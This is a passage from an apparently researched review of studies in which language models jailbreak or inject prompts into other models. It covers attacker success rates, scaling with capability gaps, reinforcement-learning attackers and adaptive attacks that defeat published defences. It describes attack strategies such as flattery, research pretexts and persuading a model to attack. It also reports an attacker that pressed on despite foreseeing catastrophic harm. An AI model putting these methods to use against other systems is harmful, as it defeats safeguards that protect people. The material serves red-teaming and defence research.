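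DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two are more closely matched than models from different companies. But R1's additional training could also have changed other abilities, such as how well it follows long instructions or stays in a role. A cleaner test would use one model with reasoning switched on and off, which Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both allow.

Qwen3 235B shows that a reasoning stage isn't enough to make a model an effective attacker. Its average harm score of 0.55 was lower than DeepSeek-V3's, although the two averages come from different numbers of requests. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, it often told the target its planned questions or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to, so the target could recognise the attack and refuse. At other times it misunderstood its job and tried to prevent a jailbreak by steering the conversation towards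 safe subjects. Neither mistake is much evidence of how well the model can solve hard problems. Both could come from poor instruction-following, its safety training or instructions that suited the other attackers better. The model's size evidently didn't prevent them, and Grok 3 Mini, the smaller model in xAI's Grok 3 family, did almost as well as DeepSeek-R1.

The Scale AI results suggest that a reasoning stage isn't necessary either. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not reasoning models in this sense, and each succeeded on more than 90% of requests against GPT-4o. But they had much more help than Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers. Human red-teamers had written their strategies, the program prompted them to plan before each conversation, and they could hold up to 90 conversations per request with the same target instead of one. Together, the two studies most likely mean that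 reasoning models need less of this support, because they plan without a separate program prompting them to.

When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the attacking models only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not appear able to succeed. The researchers developed the full instructions through extensive testing, and the attackers mostly used strategies that those instructions suggested. They used flattery or friendliness in 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69% and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. The researchers saw little creativity beyond the suggestions. They say the method makes jailbreaking accessible to non-experts, which is fair once someone with some expertise has written good instructions, since anyone can then reuse them.

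### The claim of "alignment regression"

More broadly, Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that as models get better at reasoning, they get better at breaking the safety training of earlier, less capable models. They call this "alignment regression". More capable generations could therefore make AI systems as a whole less safe, even if each new model is safer than the last. The researchers introduce this as a possibility, but in their discussion they say they have documented it.

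The experiments support only part of the claim. They show that some models available in 2025 could jailbreak older ones, such as GPT-4o, with no human involvement after the initial instructions. Showing a trend across generations would have required testing successive models from one developer against the same older target and finding that the later models succeeded more often. The study's closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek released them within weeks of each other, and they differ mainly in post-training.

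Weaker attackers had already jailbroken GPT-4 on a large share of requests, so the claim is also wrong to assume that the older models' safety training held up until stronger attackers arrived. Reasoning models may have made such attacks easier to set up, but they could do little to further weaken the safety of targets like these.

Newer targets also weren't consistently more resistant. Llama 3.1 70B, released in mid-2024, was considerably more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025, but Claude 4 Sonnet, also from 2025, was the most resistant. Reasoning ability didn't reliably protect a target. The reasoning model o4-mini had nearly the same result as Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, and Qwen3 30B, which is, did much worse. As in the earlier studies, differences between developers' safety training could easily account for most of this variation.

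Alignment regression is most worrying for older closed models that remain in service, for example inside products whose makers have not upgraded. A company can retire a closed model, retrain it or add safeguard classifiers. It can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals by further training, so they don't need a jailbreak.

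Kritz and colleagues expected attackers to improve as general ability rises, but noted that reasoning might also make targets harder to jailbreak. In a later version of their paper, they tried newer attackers against o4-mini. The best was OpenAI's reasoning model o3, closely followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits their expectation about attackers. Neither study varied attacker and target systematically, which researchers would have to do to find out which side gains more.

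### Skill and willingness

Like the earlier experiments, both studies measured skill and willingness together. The June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the clearest example. The June version scored low because it refused, so its skill as an attacker is unknown. GPT-4o agreed readily but still failed, which looks like a lack of skill, although Kritz and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have found the right instructions for it.

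GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to attack after fairly short conversations, while the Claude models took much longer to agree. Even after agreeing, an attacker sometimes refused to continue, most often while planning its first attempt. The researchers' program looked for typical refusal phrases and, when it found one, sent a fixed message reminding the model of what it had agreed to, which usually restarted the attack.

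Among the reasoning models, willingness to continue the attack mattered most after the target had first given a harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue after identifying an answer as harmful, citing ethical or safety concerns. At other times it summarised what it had learned instead of asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped after one harmful answer. Hagendorff and colleagues think this often kept it from reaching the maximum score, so its success rate of 71.43% may understate its skill. Grok 3 Mini went on to request fuller explanations and practical applications, which probably explains why it had the highest average harm score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

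An attacker can also be too willing to do its task. In one of its reviews, the Gemini attacker from the Scale AI study described the catastrophic consequences that could follow if a model gave out the plans it was seeking, then decided to push harder. Kritz and colleagues found it debatable whether this was misaligned behaviour. The attacker believed, correctly, that it was helping with safety research. But they warned that such an attacker could cause real damage if its target could run code or use the internet, and recommended using these attackers only in controlled environments.

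### The attacker's own safety training as a defence

If strong models refused to attack other models, anyone who wanted to use them this way would first have to overcome that refusal. Hagendorff and colleagues urge developers to train models not to jailbreak other models, as well as to resist being jailbroken. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that such training can work, at least against the persuasion that Scale AI tried.

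A model's willingness to attack other models can also be the weak point in its own defences, and Scale AI calls it an overlooked failure of safeguards. Getting a model to answer every kind of harmful request directly may be hard, but an adversary can focus on making it willing to attack, then have it find a jailbreak for each request. The target can be another copy of the same model. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against itself on 91% of requests, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 14.5%. The conversation that made one model willing to attack also worked on others, so an adversary may need to develop only one. Scale AI kept its conversation private for this reason, but acknowledged that a determined team could probably write its own.

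Late refusals by an attacking model are of limited use. When DeepSeek-R1 refused to continue after a successful attack, the target had already given its harmful answer, and the refusal could only prevent it from giving more. Earlier refusals would also hinder developers and independent researchers, who need the same attacks for testing, because a model can't easily tell them from a criminal who claims to be doing safety research. A developer can still run these tests by training a specialised attacker and not releasing it.

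Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence on the target's side, which doesn't depend on the attacker refusing to take part. They ended every message to the target with a fixed instruction to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought or encouraged harmful behaviour. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 replies received a harm score of 5, and the average score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 in the main experiment. This is promising for such a simple measure, but they didn't test whether it made the targets refuse harmless requests. They also didn't redesign the attacker's instructions to get around it, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

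Open weights do much more than clever persuasion to weaken safety training on the attacker's side. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more requests than any other attacker in its study, and anyone can download it. The owner of a copy can remove its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with their attackers, and no company can monitor its use or close an account. An adversary needs only one sufficiently skilled model that will comply, and can choose from any open model ever released. Refusals in closed models therefore protect a target only to the extent that those models would be better attackers than the best open model whose refusals an adversary can remove.

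## How attack success changes with the capability gap

To test whether general ability helps the attacker or the target more, researchers have to vary both models and keep the rest of the experiment fixed. Panfilov and colleagues did this with 22 attackers and 29 targets. They found that more capable attackers succeed more often and more capable targets resist better, and they fitted a formula that predicts attack success from the capability gap between attacker and target. Later work mostly supports the finding about attackers. The finding about targets is much less certain, because more capable targets have usually had more safety training too.

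### The experiment

The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*. That version covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs and proposed a "jailbreaking scaling law". The researchers revised it in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it that year. The revision covers more than 600 pairs and replaces "laws" in the title with "trends", which suits the evidence better.

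The attackers used PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, the four prompted methods from 2023 and 2024. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points of an attacker-target pair's success rate. With so few requests, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. Comparing hundreds of pairs averages out much of this noise, but not the effect of which requests were chosen, because every pair was tested on the same 50.

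All 22 attackers were unlocked, so a low success rate should reflect a lack of skill and not a refusal to attack.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects, from law to physics. Most questions have ten possible answers, so guessing earns about 10%. None of the questions are about jailbreaks, but the benchmark puts attackers and targets on one scale, and researchers had scores for nearly every model.

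### Both sides of the trend

Attackers with higher MMLU-Pro scores succeeded on more requests, and targets with higher scores complied with fewer. The first result settles whether more capable models are better attackers. The early experiments couldn't, because none of them had compared many attackers that didn't refuse the task on the same targets.

The researchers also report that success "drops sharply" once the target is more capable than the attacker. In the fitted curve, success falls smoothly as the target's advantage grows, with no threshold beyond which attacks stop working. A weaker attacker still has some chance, particularly if it can keep trying.

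The choice of judge inside the attack loop made no difference, probably because any of the 25 attempts could count as a success. The judge only had to provide feedback for the next revision, whereas an attacker limited to one prompt would need a good judge to pick the best of its drafts. A capable attacker model therefore helps an attack more than a capable judge does. This also makes the trend easier to interpret, because the better attackers weren't simply better at judging their own prompts.

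Changing the judge that produces the final score can matter more. In one comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), it changed which of two models looked more robust. Panfilov and colleagues used one classifier throughout, which keeps their comparisons consistent, but the classifier's errors could still depend on the target's ability. For example, a weak target may comply but write something too poor to count as harmful. Weak targets would then look safer than they are, and the results would understate the difference in willingness to comply between weak and strong targets.

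### The formula

A difference in raw percentage points would be a poor measure of the gap. A model that improves from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its errors, while one that improves from 90% to 95% has removed half. Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted each score p to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75. The capability gap is

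gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score).

It is positive if the attacker is more capable and zero if the two have the same score. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the results of the different attackers:

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b.

The slope k measures how much extra attacker capability helps against that target. The intercept b determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable (a gap of zero).

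Panfilov and colleagues' median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Suppose an attacker scores 0.80 and its target 0.60. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the gap is 0.98. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives log-odds of 0.91, or a predicted success rate of 71%. If the two models swap roles, the gap becomes −0.98 and the predicted rate falls to 8%. The predicted rate is 31% whenever the two models' scores are equal.

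However, the median intercept of −0.79 can't be the median of the separate intercepts in the study's appendix, because most of those are positive. The two sets of figures evidently describe different fits. The discrepancy matters because a positive intercept means that an equally capable attacker succeeds on more than half the requests. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with b = +0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

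| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success, b = −0.79 | Predicted success, b = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% | 62% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 71% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% | 23% |

The effect has the same direction in both columns, but the success rates are very different. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how much a change in the gap affects attack success than for predicting the success rate of a particular attack.

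### What happens when models improve

The formula depends only on the gap, so predicted success stays the same if attacker and target advance equally. For example, the median line predicts 8% success for an attacker at 0.60 and a target at 0.80. If both double their odds of answering a question correctly, the attacker reaches 0.75 and the target 0.89, which leaves the gap at −0.98 and the prediction at 8%.

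"Equally" here means equally in log-odds. An attacker scoring 0.60 has a predicted success rate of 48% against a target scoring 0.50. If both scores rise by 0.30, to 0.90 and 0.80, the predicted rate rises to 65%, because the same 0.10 lead is a larger gap in log-odds near the top of the scale.

The danger is greatest for a target that stays the same while attackers improve. Against a target with a capability score fixed at 0.70, the median line predicts an attack success rate of 31% for an attacker at 0.70, 54% for one at 0.80 and 82% for one at 0.90. Panfilov and colleagues made the same point in the abstract of the study's first version, writing that increasingly capable open models raise the risk to systems already in use. This is the stronger part of what Hagendorff and colleagues called alignment regression. Hagendorff and colleagues had tested too few attackers to show a trend, but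 Panfilov and colleagues' larger comparison shows one, at least for models available at the time.

All these predictions assume about 25 attempts per request, and an attacker can change that number much more easily than its own ability. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that extra turns, retries and restarts let an attacker recover from refusals and abandon approaches that aren't working.

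To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose that every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests still unbroken, as in the earlier example for Feng and colleagues' method. On the median line, an attacker with the same score as its target leaves 69% of requests unbroken after 25 attempts. After 250 attempts it would leave about 34%, raising its success rate from 31% to about 66%. To get the same improvement through capability alone, still with 25 attempts, an attacker scoring 0.60 would have to score about 0.77. Real attackers may gain less from extra attempts, but a patient adversary can partly make up for a modest capability gap.

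### Closed models and human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also tested their formula on held-out closed models. This is a harder test than fitting a line to existing results, and it is closer to what a developer would want the formula for, which is estimating attack success on a model that attackers haven't yet worked on.

The study's results are messiest for closed targets. The individual lines fitted poorly for four reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible cause is the log-odds scale. If a target resists nearly everything, most attackers succeed on only a few of the 50 requests, and the scale exaggerates the differences among them. Going from one success to two moves the log-odds by 0.71, while going from 24 to 25 moves them by 0.08. A rate of zero has no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to adjust it before fitting a line. Another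 possibility is that an attacker's exam score is a weaker predictor of its success against a target that reasons before it answers. The formula is least reliable for the targets that most resemble today's leading models.

Panfilov and colleagues extrapolated their results to human attackers, whom they assigned an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. Models can keep improving on MMLU-Pro while the human score stays fixed, so the gap shrinks and then turns negative. On the median line, a human would succeed on 64% of requests against a target scoring 0.80, 30% at 0.90 and 11% at 0.95. The researchers conclude that human red-teamers, and any other attackers of fixed ability, may become ineffective against future models.

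The direction of this forecast is plausible, but the human score it uses is a poor measure of a red-teamer's ability. The score, 0.898, matches an estimate for human experts on MMLU, the older and easier benchmark that MMLU-Pro is based on. That estimate comes mostly from the scores of top candidates in real exams, so it represents a panel of specialists, each answering in their own field. No single red-teamer knows that much law, medicine and physics. But a good red-teamer has skills that no exam measures, and can spend weeks on one target.

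An earlier result suggests that people do better than the median line predicts. GPT-4o scored about 0.73 on MMLU-Pro when the benchmark came out, so the line predicts that a human attacker would succeed 78% of the time. Kritz and colleagues quoted a success rate of 98% for human red-teamers against GPT-4o. The red-teamers didn't have the automated loop's limit of 25 attempts, so the comparison is loose, and one data point can't test a forecast about the future.

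Some newer evidence supports the forecast. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human red-teaming of Google's Gemini models may be close to saturation. Attacks transferred from a public prompt-injection contest run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Automated attackers in the same study still found attacks that worked. This is roughly what one would expect if models are outpacing human attackers but not automated ones.

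However, transferred attacks are old prompts written against other models. Their failure shows that the new models resist known attacks, and developers may have trained on similar material, but a person who could study a new model's replies might do much better. Few serious human attackers will work without a language model for long, so their ability will rise as these tools improve.

### Why exam scores in social science might matter

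Panfilov and colleagues also compared attack success with the attacker's MMLU-Pro scores in each subject, and found that it correlates with high scores on the social-science questions. They take this as a sign that persuasion is an important part of the attacker's skill, and argue that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

This interpretation fits the study's methods, since PAIR, PAP and Crescendo all rely on persuasion or on steering a conversation. A model that understands people should be better at these. It might have no advantage with an attack that uses unusual spelling or a string of characters found by calculation, so the correlation may reflect the four methods in the study as much as attacks in general.

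The statistical support is also fairly weak. Models that do well in psychology tend to do well in physics too, so it's hard to isolate the contribution of one subject. With 22 attackers, a measured correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 0.91, so small differences between subjects could easily be chance. A multiple-choice exam also tests knowledge about persuasion rather than the ability to persuade.

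*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that persuasion works between models. In its experiment, leading models talked each other into writing essays against established fact, such as a defence of creationism or a denial of climate change. The attacker received a short description of the task and had five turns. The strongest attacker, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, came up with forms of social and moral pressure that weren't in its instructions. The attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' 2025 experiment had mostly used strategies they were given.

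### Does capability protect the target?

If capability itself makes a target safer, each new generation would be harder to attack even if developers did nothing extra. If more capable targets are safer because their developers put more work into safety training, a careless developer could release a very capable model that is easy to break. Panfilov and colleagues' data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and the way they fitted their lines shows why.

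Each line describes one target with a fixed score, so only the attacker changes along it. A good fit therefore shows only that the attacker's ability matters. Comparing lines shows the effect of the target's ability. Both k and b vary between targets, whereas they would be the same if success depended only on the gap. The variation in b measures how much easier or harder a target is to break than its exam score would suggest.

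Early Llama models are the clearest outliers. They resisted attacks much better than their modest capability scores predicted, which agrees with the failure of PAIR and TAP against Llama 2 in 2023. Meta had evidently given these models unusually strict safety training, which a formula based on capability doesn't account for.

For most other models, capability and safety training increased together. A model from 2025 generally scores higher than one from 2023, and its developer has also had two more years to collect jailbreaks and train against them. Release date, safety effort and benchmark score are so closely correlated that comparing existing models can't fully separate their effects. Ideally, researchers would give models of different sizes the same safety training and attack them all in the same way.

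Two studies attacked models of different sizes from the same family. Russinovich and colleagues used Crescendo on two sizes of Llama 2 and found almost no difference between them. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with an attack that combines a harmful request with other tasks. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 97% at 8 billion. These rates don't show that larger models resist the attack better, but they are all so close to 100% that a difference would be hard to detect.

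Attacks succeeded on only 73% of requests to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4-billion-parameter model. Because the two versions are the same size, *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* concludes that post-training, the training that follows the initial text prediction, seems to matter more than size in this range. That may well be right, but capability could also explain the result, since Alibaba's update raised the model's scores on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro without changing its size.

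The same difficulty affects *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), which measured how many rounds an automated attack needed against each of 40 models. The three hardest targets were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-7B, which differ widely in size and design. Against MiMo-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, the attack needed 5.3 rounds on average for the base version and 16.9 for a version with further reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that the way developers align a model matters more than its size. But Xiaomi used that reinforcement learning mainly to improve the model at mathematics and programming, so the harder target was also the more capable one.

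Better evidence against the capability explanation comes from capable models that resist attacks poorly. Kurakin and colleagues tested several leading open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, and found their resistance to prompt injection remarkably low given their high scores on standard benchmarks. Google DeepMind ran the study and tested its own Gemini models in it too, but the scoring left little room for favouritism. A program checked whether the target had used a particular tool with the right inputs, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is harmful.

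Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in ways that could matter here. The target has to distinguish its user's instructions from text in a document, and developers train for this separately from refusing dangerous requests. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless goals, such as logging an unrelated health measurement, to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of security. A model that is good at noticing danger might therefore do worse in their test than in a real attack.

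### Attacks between equals

Scale AI's results suggest that attack success depends on more than the capability gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded against a copy of itself far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did against its own copy. When a model attacks itself, the gap is zero on any benchmark, so the two models should have succeeded equally often if only the gap mattered.

Nogueira and colleagues' essay experiment shows the same thing with newer models. They paired Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20 in all nine attacker-target combinations and ran ten conversations per combination on each of six topics. The table gives the share of each combination's 60 conversations in which the target wrote the essay at some point.

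| Attacker | Grok 4.20 as target | Qwen3.5-397B as target | Claude Opus 4.7 as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% |

The three models succeeded in 0%, 28% and 65% of conversations when attacking copies of themselves. Opus was the best attacker and the easiest target, while Grok was the worst attacker and the hardest target. If capability helped both attackers and targets, one would expect the best attacker to be among the more resistant targets.

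Several features of the experiment weaken it as a counterexample. Nogueira and colleagues didn't unlock their attackers, so the results again reflect both willingness and skill. Grok often got stuck in refusals, and Qwen got some of its zeros on the most sensitive topics because it declined to argue the case. The topics were also milder than most of HarmBench. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether a model should write a one-sided essay on creationism, and Opus often insisted on labeling its climate essay as one-sided advocacy. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, still counted such essays as successes, and it was also one of the three models under test.

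The choice of topic had a larger effect than the choice of target. As a target, Opus wrote the creationist essay in all 30 conversations and the Holocaust-denial essay in none. The three models together wrote one Holocaust-denial essay in 90 conversations. A single value of b for each target doesn't show these differences. A developer can make a model very resistant on one subject and leave it easily persuaded on another, so the average depends on which requests a test includes.

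### Further evidence on the attacker's side

Later studies more consistently support the finding that more capable models are better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues ran groups of cooperating AI agents against a range of targets and found that every target's resistance fell significantly as the attackers became more capable. Their result extends the trend to much newer models and from jailbreaks to prompt injection. Their attack also differs in kind from the four that Panfilov and colleagues used, so the trend is less likely to have depended on those methods.

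*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* varied the size of the model that wrote the attacks and found that the larger model helped most against the most resistant target. Replacing Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B raised the success rate from 98% to 99% against the smallest target, from 95% to 96% against the original 4-billion-parameter model, and from 57% to 73% against its more resistant update. This is roughly what a curve in log-odds predicts, since the same improvement in the attacker adds many more percentage points when the success rate is near one half than when it is near 100%.

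Nogueira and colleagues found a plateau that the formula doesn't predict. They tested attackers of increasing size from the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, against its largest member, and the gains levelled off. Even the largest attacker succeeded in only 28% of conversations, so the plateau wasn't due to success rates nearing 100%. One likely explanation is refusals, because a larger attacker that declines to argue for racial hierarchies gains nothing from being more persuasive. Another is that some targets have firm limits on certain topics that five turns of argument can't shift. Repeating the experiment with unlocked attackers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

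In the three-model comparison, too, the best attacker depended on the subject. Opus had the highest average success rate, at 41%, compared with 34% for Qwen and 12% for Grok. But Qwen did better than Opus on the supposed link between race and intelligence, with 23% compared with 13%. Each attacker had only 30 conversations per topic, so that difference could be chance, and the attackers' own refusals also complicate the comparison.

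### MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for capability

Any error in the benchmark scores also makes the capability gap inaccurate. Panfilov and colleagues scored the open models without chain of thought, so the models had to answer without first working through the problem in writing. Models usually do better on MMLU-Pro when they can reason first, and developers normally publish scores obtained that way. If a closed target was scored with reasoning and its attackers were scored without it, the attackers will look weaker than they are.

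If reasoning would raise every attacker's log-odds by the same amount, c, then the measured gap is too small by c and the fitted intercept, b, is too high by k × c. The slope doesn't change. For example, an attacker that scores 0.55 without reasoning and 0.70 with it has c = 0.65, which adds 1.12 to the intercept at the median slope, enough to turn −0.79 positive. The finding that better attackers succeed more often would therefore still hold, but comparisons between open and closed targets might not.

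A second problem is that the leading models have come close to the ceiling of MMLU-Pro, which was difficult for the best models in 2024. Small errors have larger effects near the top of the scale, because an extra percentage point adds 0.12 to the log-odds at 0.90 but only 0.04 at 0.60. Some of the benchmark's questions also have wrong or ambiguous answers, which limits how high even a perfect model can score. Two models at that limit would have a gap of zero, even if one were far more capable at planning, persuasion or research. Extending the formula to today's best models would require a harder benchmark, and k and b might have different values on it.

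A general exam also doesn't measure specialised skill. Panfilov and colleagues unlocked their attackers but didn't train them in attacking, so the curve describes capable models following written instructions. Training could raise an attacker's success rate well above the curve. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker trained to attack succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with the same number of queries to the target.

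## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and defenders trained against them

A developer can train a model to attack another by rewarding it each time the target fails, as Perez and colleagues did with reinforcement learning in 2022. This training can make a fairly small model a much better attacker, and the developer can then train the target on the attacks. By July 2026 OpenAI had trained one attacker with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its commercial models.

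### What the attacker controls and what earns reward

An attacker in training controls only text that a real adversary could write. For a jailbreak, that is the user's message. For a prompt injection, it is usually content that the target will read, such as part of a web page, and the attacker can't change the user's request or the developer's instructions. Each attack has a set goal. After the judge scores the target's response, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely.

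Prompt injections are harder to score than offensive replies, because the same behaviour, such as adding a link to an answer, can be right if the user wanted it and wrong if the instruction came from a web page. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) therefore gave each goal its own test in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a large and varied set of goals, each with a criterion for success. The reward was a judge model's estimate of the probability that the target's response met the criterion. For jailbreaks, they took the goals from an existing collection of human attempts to get harmful answers. They averaged the goal-specific score with one from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects harmful text in general.

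### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to maximise its average reward, which it can do by sending its best prompt every time. If one prompt works 90% of the time and a hundred others work 85% of the time, using the others lowers the average. But developers want the others too, because varied attacks expose different weaknesses and make better training material. Repetition may also help explain why random text changes overtook a trained attacker within 15 attempts in Feng and colleagues' tests.

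Beutel and colleagues changed the reward so that repetition no longer paid. During training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and could see its earlier attempts. The reward for each attempt was a product:

reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The similarity term applied only to the first attempt. It compared the attack with a simple sample written for the same goal, which kept attacks with different goals from becoming alike. The difference term applied only to later attempts, and the brevity term stopped the attacker from padding its prompts with irrelevant text to make them look different.

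Multiplying the terms prevents the attacker from neglecting one of them. Suppose one attempt scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference, and another scores 0.7 and 0.6. Adding the scores gives 1.1 and 1.3, so the repetitive first attempt does almost as well as the second. Multiplying them gives 0.10 and 0.42.

To measure difference, the researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two prompts about different crimes have different embeddings even if they use the same trick, so they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. If P projects an embedding e onto the directions that the goals occupy, the remainder is e − eP, which mostly reflects style. The difference score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attempt's remainder and any earlier attempt's remainder. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings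 point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The table gives their jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs for each trained attacker. Success is the share of attacks whose responses were flagged by the moderation classifier. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
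| Prompted, with no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for novelty (the "curiosity" method) | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given separate goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker rewarded mainly for success nearly always succeeded, but with almost identical prompts. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were about ten times as diverse in style. The curiosity method was unreliable, with a spread of 42 points around its average success rate, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* (2024) similarly reports that rewards based on past attacks can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training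 continues.

### Small attackers against a larger target

The attackers in these experiments were the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer and more capable model. The high success rates in the table count any response that the moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had given the specific help requested, success fell to 15% for the attacker with separate goals and examples, and to 3% for the two attackers that were also rewarded for being different. The attacker rewarded mainly for success scored zero. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke harmful text of some kind, because that was the easier half of the reward.

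The prompt-injection results are better evidence because success depended only on the goal-specific test. The attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts without attack training, while the trained versions averaged between 32% and 42%. The trained versions had practiced on injections in web pages. The test used new goals and placed the injections in the output of software tools, so the skill carried over to a new setting. A small attacker can therefore learn to beat a larger target fairly often, but GPT-4 Turbo was the only target tested, so these experiments don't show whether the attacker would also beat others.

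### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing a defence against a list of known attacks can mislead developers about whether it works. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences with methods adjusted to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

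The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around the untrusted input, for example by marking which parts to trust or repeating the user's request.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the target on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are safeguard classifiers.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and look for signs that the input has changed the model's behaviour.

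The attacks came from four families: gradient methods, search, reinforcement learning and human testing. The researchers found gradient methods such as GCG unreliable. Their search method kept a pool of candidate attacks, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write variations on them, and kept the ones that scored best. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacker without safety training made five attempts per session, seeing the target's output and a score after each. The attacker ran 32 sessions on each test item, and training then made the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers also held an online contest for human testers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

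The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the target perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Its score in that experiment stayed low for a long time, then jumped once it had found a few partly successful prompts to refine.

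The researchers used search to attack the defences they tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and encounters planted instructions. The static columns show the success rate of one fixed attack template. The adaptive columns show the share of 80 scenarios in which search found a working attack within 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
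|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (some scenarios excluded) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a static test would have given a perfect score to any defence, including one that did nothing. Search still broke the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

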